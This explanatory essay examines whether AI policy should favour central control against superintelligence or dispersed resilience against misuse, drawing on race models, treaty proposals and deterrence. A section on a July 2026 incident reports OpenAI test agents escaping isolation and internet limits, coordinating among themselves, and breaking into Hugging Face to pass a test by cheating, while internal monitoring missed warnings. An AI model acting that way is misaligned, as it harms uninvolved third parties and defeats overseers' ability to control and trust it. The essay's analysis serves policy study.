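# Central control against superintelligence, dispersed resilience against misuse: a dilemma in AI policy

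## The dilemma and the terms it uses

Governments that want to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe face two dangers. One is misuse, which is harm that people do by using AI for their own ends, whether as lone attackers, companies or governments. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Most writing about loss of control concerns a possible superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some precautions help against both dangers, but the usual remedies conflict on who should hold powerful AI.

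The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present that conflict as a dilemma for policymakers in *AI as Normal Technology*, and call the tension "inescapable". The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in April 2025. They argue that defending against a superintelligence requires humanity to unite against a common enemy, and so to accept central control, where one body or very few have authority over who may build, obtain or use powerful AI. Defending against misuse, they say, requires policymakers to prevent concentration of power, where one actor or very few hold most of the capability, wealth or authority that AI gives. Often that means making powerful AI more widely available.

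*AI as Normal Technology* defines misuse broadly. It includes terrorism and cyberwarfare, but describes extractive business practices that magnify inequality as the most common case. In slides with the same title, Narayanan adds that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate as well as government power. Much of the two authors' concern about central control is therefore about misuse other than terrorism.

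Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, means policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A government can restrict exports of compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), require a licence to build or distribute powerful models, or prohibit open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it.

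Resilience is a society's capacity to limit, absorb and recover from harm from any source. Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who list it with risk analysis, precaution and liability as ways to govern a new technology. In practice it means preparing so that an attack or accident does less damage, for example by filtering out phishing emails, screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing software flaws faster. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor object that nonproliferation relies on one chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Engineers call such a chokepoint a single point of failure, meaning a component whose failure brings down everything that depends on it.

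Narayanan and Kapoor think that compromise, policymakers' usual response to opposed demands, is unlikely to work here. Some measures, such as transparency about AI systems, help against both superintelligence and misuse, so they require no compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three of them to help however AI develops. Some other measures reduce one danger but increase the other. Limits on who may have powerful models might contain a superintelligence, but they leave the market to fewer firms. Open releases give defenders access to AI, but they might also release an uncontrollable system.

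That opposition does not by itself rule out a compromise. A speed limit trades travel time against deaths, but that doesn't make every possible limit a bad one. Ruling out compromise also requires showing that half-measures fail on both counts. The essay comes close to this claim when it discusses enforcement. Malicious actors can ignore licence rules, and the cost of training a model keeps falling, so a partial restriction might concentrate the market and still not keep the capability from the people it was aimed at. How far that is true depends on how easily people can get around restrictions in practice.

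### The argument in four premises

Set out as an argument, the dilemma has four premises:

1. Defence against superintelligence needs central control over AI.
2. Defence against misuse needs dispersal, with AI capability and the means of defence in many independent hands.
3. A society cannot have both together.
4. Policymakers cannot know which threat is greater.

The following sections test the premises in this order. The last premise is that policymakers don't know which threat is greater. If they knew, they would still face a painful trade-off, but they would know which way to lean. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts are unlikely to reach consensus on this question, and they reject numerical estimates of catastrophic risk as ungrounded.

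### Two views of AI's future

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a general-purpose tool like electricity or the internet, which spreads gradually and which people can and should keep under their control. They offer this as a description of current AI, a forecast and a piece of advice. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that effects will come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because somebody has to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Productivity gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central generating station, and factory owners got them only by redesigning their factories around the production line. The original essay cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for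 only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

Their optimism about loss of control rests on a distinction between capability and power, where power means the ability to change the environment. A more capable AI system may gain more power, and with enough power it may escape human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would use audits, monitoring, fail-safes and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives each actor only the access its task requires, to keep capable systems from gaining power. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can do this with a sufficiently capable system, so they focus instead on alignment, the attempt to train AI systems to behave as people intend.

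Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2026 essay that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Their argument about misuse relies on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on society's ability to shift that balance.

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It also appeared in April 2025. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the group expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, and those do the research faster still. The group expects progress to become extremely steep but stay smooth, without a discontinuous jump.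 It thinks the resulting systems will make today's arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant.

The AI Futures Project also disputes the evidence for slow adoption. It accepts that hospitals and courts are cautious, but argues that the boldest adopters set the pace and that the ones that matter most are AI developers themselves, governments and armed forces. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through the institutions they work for. The two camps are partly counting different things, since one reports hours of use and the other reports users. The AI Futures Project thinks hours are the wrong measure, because a government adviser could get a tariff policy out of a single session. The group agrees that monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI systems are close to human level, but expects them to fail against systems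 far above that level.

In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues from both camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its central concept is strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), defined as AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything humans can, only faster and cheaper. Both camps broadly agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that things would not be normal at all if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. At the time, the *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035.

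The two sides disagree over whether and when AI crosses a threshold, so policymakers have little to guide them beforehand. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, participants from both sides looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. Policymakers also have no obvious midpoint to plan for. Narayanan and Kapoor consider each view a coherent account of how technology affects society, warn that a mixture may contradict itself, and admit that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his and Kapoor's framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

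### What can be centralised

A need for central control and a need for dispersal collide only if they apply to the same thing. "Control over AI" covers at least five:

| What | Central form | Dispersed form |
|---|---|---|
| Development | One or a few frontier developers (the companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their time) | Many companies, universities and states train capable models |
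| Access to models | Only approved organisations may use the strongest models | Anyone can download them or use them online |
| Control over use | A government or the model's developer decides what the model may do, and for whom | The organisations and people who use the model set its limits |
| Regulatory authority | One regulator oversees all AI | Several regulators share the field or compete in it |
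| Defence | One agency or company finds and stops attacks | Hospitals, banks, software makers and others protect their own systems |

One of these can be centralized while another is dispersed. A state could restrict development to three companies and still have them supply every hospital with a model that searches its software for flaws. Self-driving cars in the United States are a real example. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four major companies in that industry, so development was concentrated, but federal, state and local authorities shared oversight, and companies knew they could lose their licences. The essay praises this arrangement, which it calls polycentric, meaning it has several regulators instead of one.

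The AI Futures Project disputes the dilemma on this point. In its reply, the group calls the essay's picture of nonproliferation a strawman, because it does not want to ban open models while leaving corporate AI alone. Most proposals, it says, either restrict what companies may do or take the form of treaties, such as an agreement between the United States and China to slow down. It argues that such measures reduce both concentration of power and the risk from misaligned AI, and also improve the standing of open models against large corporations. In the terms of the table, the group would strengthen regulatory authority to check the companies that dominate development. This is a fair answer to the example of a ban on open-weight models, but it does not address the power of the regulators. Rules strong enough to slow companies in both countries would give considerable power to whoever enforced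 them.

Control over use needs a finer scale than central or dispersed. Narayanan and Kapoor supply one, a ladder that runs from the most centralised place where control can sit down to the least:

1. governments
2. model developers
3. application developers
4. deployers
5. end users

Several parties have some control over a chatbot that advises doctors. A government may license the underlying model, and the model's developer trains it to refuse certain requests. A software firm builds a medical product on the model. The hospital, as deployer, decides which staff may use the product and for what, and the doctor decides whether to follow the answer. In what the essay calls the nonproliferation mindset, control sits as high as possible in this chain from government to doctor, while in the resilience mindset it usually sits as low as possible.

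Because model developers are so near the top, private companies can exercise central control without any law. The essay's examples of nonproliferation include a developer removing dual-use capabilities (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) from a model, or preventing other firms from fine-tuning it (training it further for their own purposes). Another example is giving a chatbot access to a user's search history so that it can judge whether a request is malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor think measures like this last one are self-defeating, because they give AI systems more autonomy and more sensitive data, and so more of the power that people who fear superintelligence want to keep from them.

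### AI capability in late 2026

Recent events make it hard to treat either threat as distant. In September 2026 the newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade* judged two new models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, to be very good. It also reported a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that capabilities are developing rapidly and alignment is not keeping pace. Platformer reported that during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations that summer, a swarm of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) successfully attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since declared that superintelligence "is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He was apparently reacting to an Anthropic mathematician who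 believes he has proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem, with the help of the company's Claude chatbot. Nobody has verified the proof, and an executive's forecast is weak evidence. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from August 2026 titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which rests on two case studies. But in May 2026 they estimated that publicly available capabilities were at most a few months behind the frontier, so an attacker without access to the best closed model may not have to wait long for an open-weight model that can do the same work.

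## Why defence against superintelligence is said to need central control

The first premise is that defence against superintelligence needs central control over AI. Its supporters argue that a superintelligence that escaped human control could harm everyone, wherever it was developed. The world's safety would then depend on the least careful developer, because one company's precautions do nothing to contain another company's system. They conclude that somebody must be able to stop every developer, and that this takes central control.

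Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, agree that a single loss of control could endanger everybody. They describe three ways it might happen. Somebody could deliberately release a system without safeguards. A developer could lose control of AI systems that do AI research without human help. Or companies and armed forces could come to depend on AI so heavily that people no longer make the real decisions. The argument about the least careful developer doesn't apply to the third case, because this dependence could develop gradually even if every developer were careful.

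Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute an earlier premise, that one failure could harm everyone, because they expect people to keep even very capable systems from gaining that much power.

### The arithmetic of many developers

Suppose that each developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that these chances are independent. If p is the risk from each developer and n is the number of developers, then

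total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The total risk is 2% with one developer, 9.6% with five, and 33% with twenty. The 2% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure.

Developers also differ in how much risk they pose. If four have a risk of 0.5% each and a fifth has a risk of 20%, the total is 21.6%. Closing down the four careful developers would only reduce it to 20%, whereas making the fifth as careful as the others would reduce it to 2.5%. An authority that can constrain the riskiest developer would therefore reduce the total more than one that only limits the number of developers.

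The formula treats p as fixed, but p probably changes with n. Rivalry may lead developers to cut corners. If it doubled each of the five developers' risk to 4%, the total risk would be 18.5%. Mutual scrutiny may lower p, because competitors have reason to test each other's claims and publicise each other's failures, and worried employees can move to another developer. If scrutiny cut each developer's risk to 0.4%, the total risk from five would be about the same as from one developer at 2%. A lone project would have no rivals to race against, but it would also lose their scrutiny, and if secrecy or complacency raised its risk above 9.6%, it would be more dangerous than five developers at 2% each.

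It is also doubtful that failures would be independent, because leading developers train their models in similar ways and may share the same undiscovered flaw. If every failure came from a shared flaw, all five developers would fail or none would, and the chance of at least one failure would stay at 2% however many developers there were.

The case for a single developer also weakens if the danger is very high. If each developer has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, five developers make one almost certain, but a single developer still leaves a 90% chance. Anyone who thinks the risk is that high should want no developers at all.

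### Rivalry and honest error

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how rivalry could raise the risk of disaster. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

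A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. With e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

The simplest case is the one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

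s = μ/(e × n)

so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero once μ is at least e × n. With full enmity and μ = 1, two teams produce a 50% risk and five produce an 80% risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
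|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When μ is high, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

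Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the best way to address the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. This only partly supports the premise. In the simplest case the risk depends on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so halving enmity does as much good as halving the number of teams. They also suggest building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims, none of which needs a controller. In the table, teams that know nothing are never worse off than the others, and at μ = 5 five teams become far more dangerous once they can see each other's capabilities. A central monitor that told every developer how far its rivals had got might therefore do harm unless it could also enforce precautions.

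The model cannot be used to estimate how dangerous a lone project would be. In the model, a team without rivals has no reason to skip precautions, so its risk is zero. Real projects also fail through incompetence or misplaced confidence, which the model leaves out.

A second result concerns misplaced confidence and does not depend on rivalry. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members want only the common good and can each take a step that affects all the others. They show that if each member acts on personal judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group, because one member who overestimates the benefits is enough.

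Suppose releasing a model would do more harm than good, but each developer able to release it has a 10% chance of concluding that release would do more good than harm. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one mistakenly releases it is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 88% with twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, list group decisions, deliberation and a norm of deferring to others as remedies. Not all of these remedies require a single controller. In the same example, five developers deciding by majority vote would release the model by mistake less than 1% of the time, compared with 10% for a lone controller. Requiring unanimity would make a mistaken release almost impossible. But if the release were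 a good idea and each developer had the same 10% chance of misjudging it, unanimity would block it 41% of the time.

Critics have two replies. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents are not inherently subject to the curse, and that those who allow for their own fallibility suffer less from it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that the original paper concedes that the historical record does not support the principle of conformity. This concession matters less for superintelligence than for most things, because history contains only mistakes that humanity survived, and the argument for central control concerns one that it might not survive.

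### Policing and global governance

Bostrom takes the argument furthest in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have little capacity to prevent crimes, the world has little capacity to govern itself, and people's motives vary so much that almost any act will appeal to a few of them.

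In his best-known thought experiment, in the version that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can make a nuclear weapon from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might ban research in nuclear physics, or try to get rid of all glass, metal or sources of current. If they failed, factions might fight with nuclear weapons until nobody could build another bomb.

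The Next Web (2019) lists the four remedies that Bostrom considers: restricting technological development, ensuring that no large population with the usual range of human motives exists, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. Bostrom thinks that general protection would require both of the last two, because policing deals with individuals and small groups, while governance deals with states that are tempted to defect because of their vital interests. He treats this as a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

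Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's illustration also differs from present-day AI, because glass and batteries are everywhere, while the most capable models need thousands of specialised chips from a handful of factories. As long as that holds, a government that wants to stop dangerous training has to monitor data centres rather than everybody. The bomb is also a case of misuse, since people set it off. If Bostrom is right about it, central control might sometimes be the better defence against misuse too, and the two threats would not always call for opposite defences.

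### A treaty and a threat of sabotage

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, and its technical governance team drafted a treaty to stop everyone from doing so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the halt has to be global. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

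The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Signatories would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Anyone with more than 16 H100-class chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

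The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea". They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 4 × 10²² after three years. Without limits on research, the ceiling would soon do little to restrain capabilities, and inspectors would eventually have to worry about home computers.

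MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the fifteen articles describes an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by unanimous consensus. A technical body under the council inspects facilities and can pause a training run that concerns it. In an emergency, its director-general can change key thresholds for up to thirty days. Both American and Chinese inspectors must approve monitored runs. If a country or company tries to build superintelligence anyway, members may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on its facilities.

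This treaty would centralise authority over training, chips and some research. Two governments would hold that authority, including over many countries that have no seat on the council. Either government could veto a decision, so even this treaty would have no single controller. It would also create no monopoly, since nobody could build the dangerous systems, though people could go on using existing models.

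Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but answer that without a treaty one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be worse. This answer depends on when superintelligence will arrive. If it is decades away, the treaty creates its dangers now, long before anyone needs its protection.

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose strategy came out in March 2025, share this fear but propose a different policy. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger it, and no state could check that the others had stopped. They also reject a single government-led project to build superintelligence, because satellites could detect it, missiles could reach it, and China would try to stop it before it succeeded.

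Hendrycks and colleagues propose to rely on deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, whether they fear that it will lose control of the system or use the system against them. Rivals could start with spying and escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough to tell ordinary AI services from threatening projects.

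Deterrence needs no world authority, so it is a counterexample to the strictest form of the premise. But Hendrycks and colleagues say that it works only among rational actors, and they don't expect it to restrain terrorists. They therefore want states to track advanced chips as closely as enriched uranium and to guard the parameters of the strongest models, which would still leave a few states in control of who may have powerful AI.

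Deterrence also has a version of the unilateralist's curse. Under MAIM, a project must expect sabotage if any rival considers it too dangerous. If each of five rivals independently had a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a threat, the chance that at least one would attack would be 41%. Greater transparency would lower that chance, but each additional rival capable of sabotage would raise it.

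*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, but judges it more likely to slow AI development than to stop it permanently. It also points to the risk of military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of a missile strike would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued that such protection is impractical, because underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars and still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. They would also like states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

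The moratorium that Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss is voluntary and has no verification. MIRI's draft, published eight months later, includes inspections and permits force, so it is closer to their own policy than it first appears. Both policies depend on outsiders finding out in time that a project has become dangerous.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI failed to find this out about its own systems. Its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains that it was testing how well several models could hack and had reduced their safeguards to do so. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, exchanged messages, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's servers, largely to pass the test by cheating. No human had directed them to do this. Shivam's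 *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly, on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they were already invalid.

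Signs had been appearing for two months. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found traces of the agents on Hugging Face from 13 May. The agents had taken over two user accounts and appeared to be testing the site for weaknesses, though he and other researchers found no evidence of a breach at that stage.

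All this counts against relying on one central monitor. OpenAI had every advantage such a monitor could have, including the agents' written reasoning and control of the computers they ran on, and it still noticed after its victim did. Part of the problem was that what one team saw did not reach the people who had to act, which could easily happen in a large international inspectorate too. The people who did notice had different vantage points and did not need anyone's permission to look.

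But outsiders could see only part of what happened. Hugging Face could tell that somebody had broken in, but the evidence that it was OpenAI's test agents was in OpenAI's records. An inspector with a right to those records might have connected the May observations with the July incident. Instead, outsiders saw what OpenAI chose to show them. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Straits Times adds that OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them publicly. These are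 good reasons for a legal right of inspection, although more than one body could hold that right.

MIRI's treaty would have dealt with the problem earlier. The main model involved was almost certainly far above the treaty's ceiling, so OpenAI could not lawfully have trained it. Once such models exist, limiting training is not enough. Scher and colleagues accept that regulators would then also have to control how people run AI systems, which would be more invasive.

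The incident is only weak evidence about superintelligence. One developer's lapse harmed a company that had no part in the test, but the agents took a limited amount of private data and people regained control within days. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, so the number of developers who could make the same mistake is likely to grow. Hugging Face could defend its own servers but could not switch off the agents attacking them. OpenAI could, and it began to stop the test runs on 19 July.

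## Why defence against misuse is said to need many independent defenders

The second premise is that defence against misuse requires AI capability and the means of defence to be spread among many independent parties. The argument is simplest for misuse by small actors such as criminals and terrorists. Misuse by governments and large companies raises further problems, because they may hold the central controls themselves.

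A ransomware gang can attack any hospital in the world, and a terrorist who wants a pathogen can try any laboratory or supplier. No single agency can guard them all. A hospital's own technicians decide when to update its computers, volunteers maintain much of the software that runs on them, and firms that make synthetic DNA decide which orders to fill. Supporters of the premise add that if attackers use AI to find weak points, these defenders need AI that can find those weak points first.

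Many places need protection, but this does not prove that strong AI has to be available in all of them. A central agency could use the best model to search everyone's software for flaws and then send out repairs, though hospitals and other users would still have to install them. The premise that defence needs many independent defenders therefore requires further reasons for making capable AI widely available.

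### Guarding the target instead of the model

AI developers try to prevent misuse by training their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to remain unreliable, because a request often doesn't show what it is for. They give the example of an attacker tricking a company's employees into revealing their passwords. The attacker collects personal details from social media, picks out people who have posted a lot about themselves, writes each of them a persuasive email, and uses any passwords they send back. A marketing department might ask a model for the same kind of email. Only the attacker's own code links the steps into a crime, and the model has no access to that code.

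A model strict enough to stop an attacker from writing fraudulent emails would also refuse legitimate requests from marketing staff. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals hinder casual wrongdoers, but they want the main defences to be "downstream" of the model, where the attack arrives. For fraudulent email, these include scanners that spot suspicious messages, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. Most already exist, because people were sending such emails long before AI could write them.

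Fraudulent email is a favourable example for the argument because every step looks innocent. A request for help in making a virus more contagious has far fewer innocent explanations, so refusing it harms the public less. Refusal may therefore be more useful against the rarest and worst kinds of misuse than against common ones.

### One supplier or ten

The risk from uniform software is another reason for dispersal. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if many products rely on the same AI model, an attacker who finds a flaw in the model can exploit it in all of them. They compare this to the worms of the 2000s, programs that copied themselves between computers and targeted Microsoft Windows.

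Suppose a thousand hospitals depend on AI models, and each model has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that disables every hospital using it. If all the hospitals buy from one supplier, they have a 10% chance each year of all failing together. If ten independent suppliers serve a hundred hospitals each, that chance falls to one in ten billion. The expected number of hospital failures is 100 a year in either case, but with ten suppliers the chance that at least one model fails rises from 10% to 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

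The better arrangement depends on how many closures the health system can absorb by sending patients to hospitals that are still open. The table shows the yearly chance that closures exceed that number.

| Closures the system can absorb | One supplier | Ten suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% |
| 200 | 10% | 7% |
| 300 | 10% | 1.3% |

Dispersal suits harms that stay bounded, where the people who escape a failure can help those who don't. If a criminal shuts down one hospital, for example, the others can take its patients. But if a superintelligence escaped from one of ten developers and could harm everyone, no unharmed part of the world would be left to help. Central control suits harms like this, where one failure is ruinous and it matters most to keep the number of possible failures down. The first two premises can therefore both be right, because they apply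 to different kinds of harm.

Misuse and loss of control can each cause either bounded or ruinous harm. An engineered pandemic would be misuse, but it could be ruinous. The intrusion into Hugging Face was a loss of control, and people contained it within days. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe how concentration could make an accident ruinous. An AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device might destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They regard the concentration as a bigger problem than the accident.

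The advantage of having ten suppliers depends on their failing independently, which they may not do. If all ten build their products on the same model, and flaws in that model account for half of each supplier's risk, the chance that all ten fail together is about 5%, rather than one in ten billion. A hospital administrator comparing the ten brands might not know that they share a weakness.

Small suppliers may also be worse at security. If each of the ten had a 20% chance of failing, the expected number of closures would double to 200, and the chance of more than 200 closures would be 32%, compared with 10% for a single, more careful supplier. But a single supplier would also attract more attacks, because a flaw that gives access to a thousand hospitals is worth more to a criminal than one that gives access to a hundred. Its chance of failing might therefore be higher than 10%.

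### Bug-finding tools and worms

Cybersecurity has already been through a similar change, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Programs called fuzzers feed software many unusual inputs to see what makes it fail, and symbolic execution engines systematically work out what a program would do along its many possible paths. For years both have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them for free. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. A software company can read and correct all its own code, while an outsider may have to work from the finished product.

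Narayanan and Kapoor report that Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools for open-source software, and that the tools now find potential security problems more effectively. They warn that if developers made their models useless for finding bugs, defenders would lose this help, while determined attackers could train their own models. They therefore want policymakers to consider the balance between offence and defence in each field, not only how AI can help attackers.

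Computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that for a short time they completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, automating their testing, distributing repairs faster, and paying "bug bounties" to people who reported flaws. Nobody responded by restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor think government help with security might have reduced the harm in the meantime, and they don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default.

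They also describe how the United States government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door for reading private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. The courts and the executive branch eventually rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But the authors also mention that terrorists used dynamite so widely that Americans accepted more government surveillance, so their history includes a case in which society tolerated more central power in response to a new tool for small attackers.

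These precedents may not fully apply to AI agents. A fuzzer finds a flaw, but somebody has to turn it into a working attack, choose a victim and get past the victim's other protections. For many years this took skill, which kept the number of dangerous attackers small. The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out such steps themselves. An AI system that does all of the work could give the same power to the much larger number of people who have no skill.

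Defenders with little money are the most exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor give schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as examples. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted red-teaming, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and would extend bug bounties beyond technology companies' products. A small hospital with free access to a capable model would still need someone to run it and time to fix the weaknesses it found.

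### Screening orders for DNA

Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a recipe isn't enough to make a biological weapon. An attacker also has to buy materials, get access to specialised equipment and have practical skill that written instructions don't convey. Defenders can intervene at each of these steps. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, authorities can track hazardous materials, and trusted experts can try to make dangerous compounds with the help of AI to find gaps in the controls. AI can also help judge how risky a new compound is.

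Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these measures would work just as well against a terrorist who had learned everything from books or the internet, so they don't regard bioterrorism as a risk specific to AI. This is a good argument for screening, but it doesn't show how many more people would attempt an attack, or succeed at one, with an AI tutor to explain what went wrong at every stage.

DNA screening also shows that many defenders can be weaker than one. Suppose that twenty firms sell synthetic DNA, each independently catches 90% of dangerous orders, and an attacker tries all of them. The chance that at least one firm fills the order is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If each firm catches 99%, the chance falls to 18%. It would fall much further if firms told each other about suspicious orders, because the attacker could then be caught at the first attempt. If one firm doesn't screen at all, the attacker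 can buy from it no matter how well the other nineteen screen.

One badly protected hospital does not usually make the others unsafe. Among DNA suppliers, however, protection has to be both dispersed and uniform, and somebody with authority over all of them has to require it. A law requiring every supplier to screen orders would be central regulation, but it would not restrict who may have AI.

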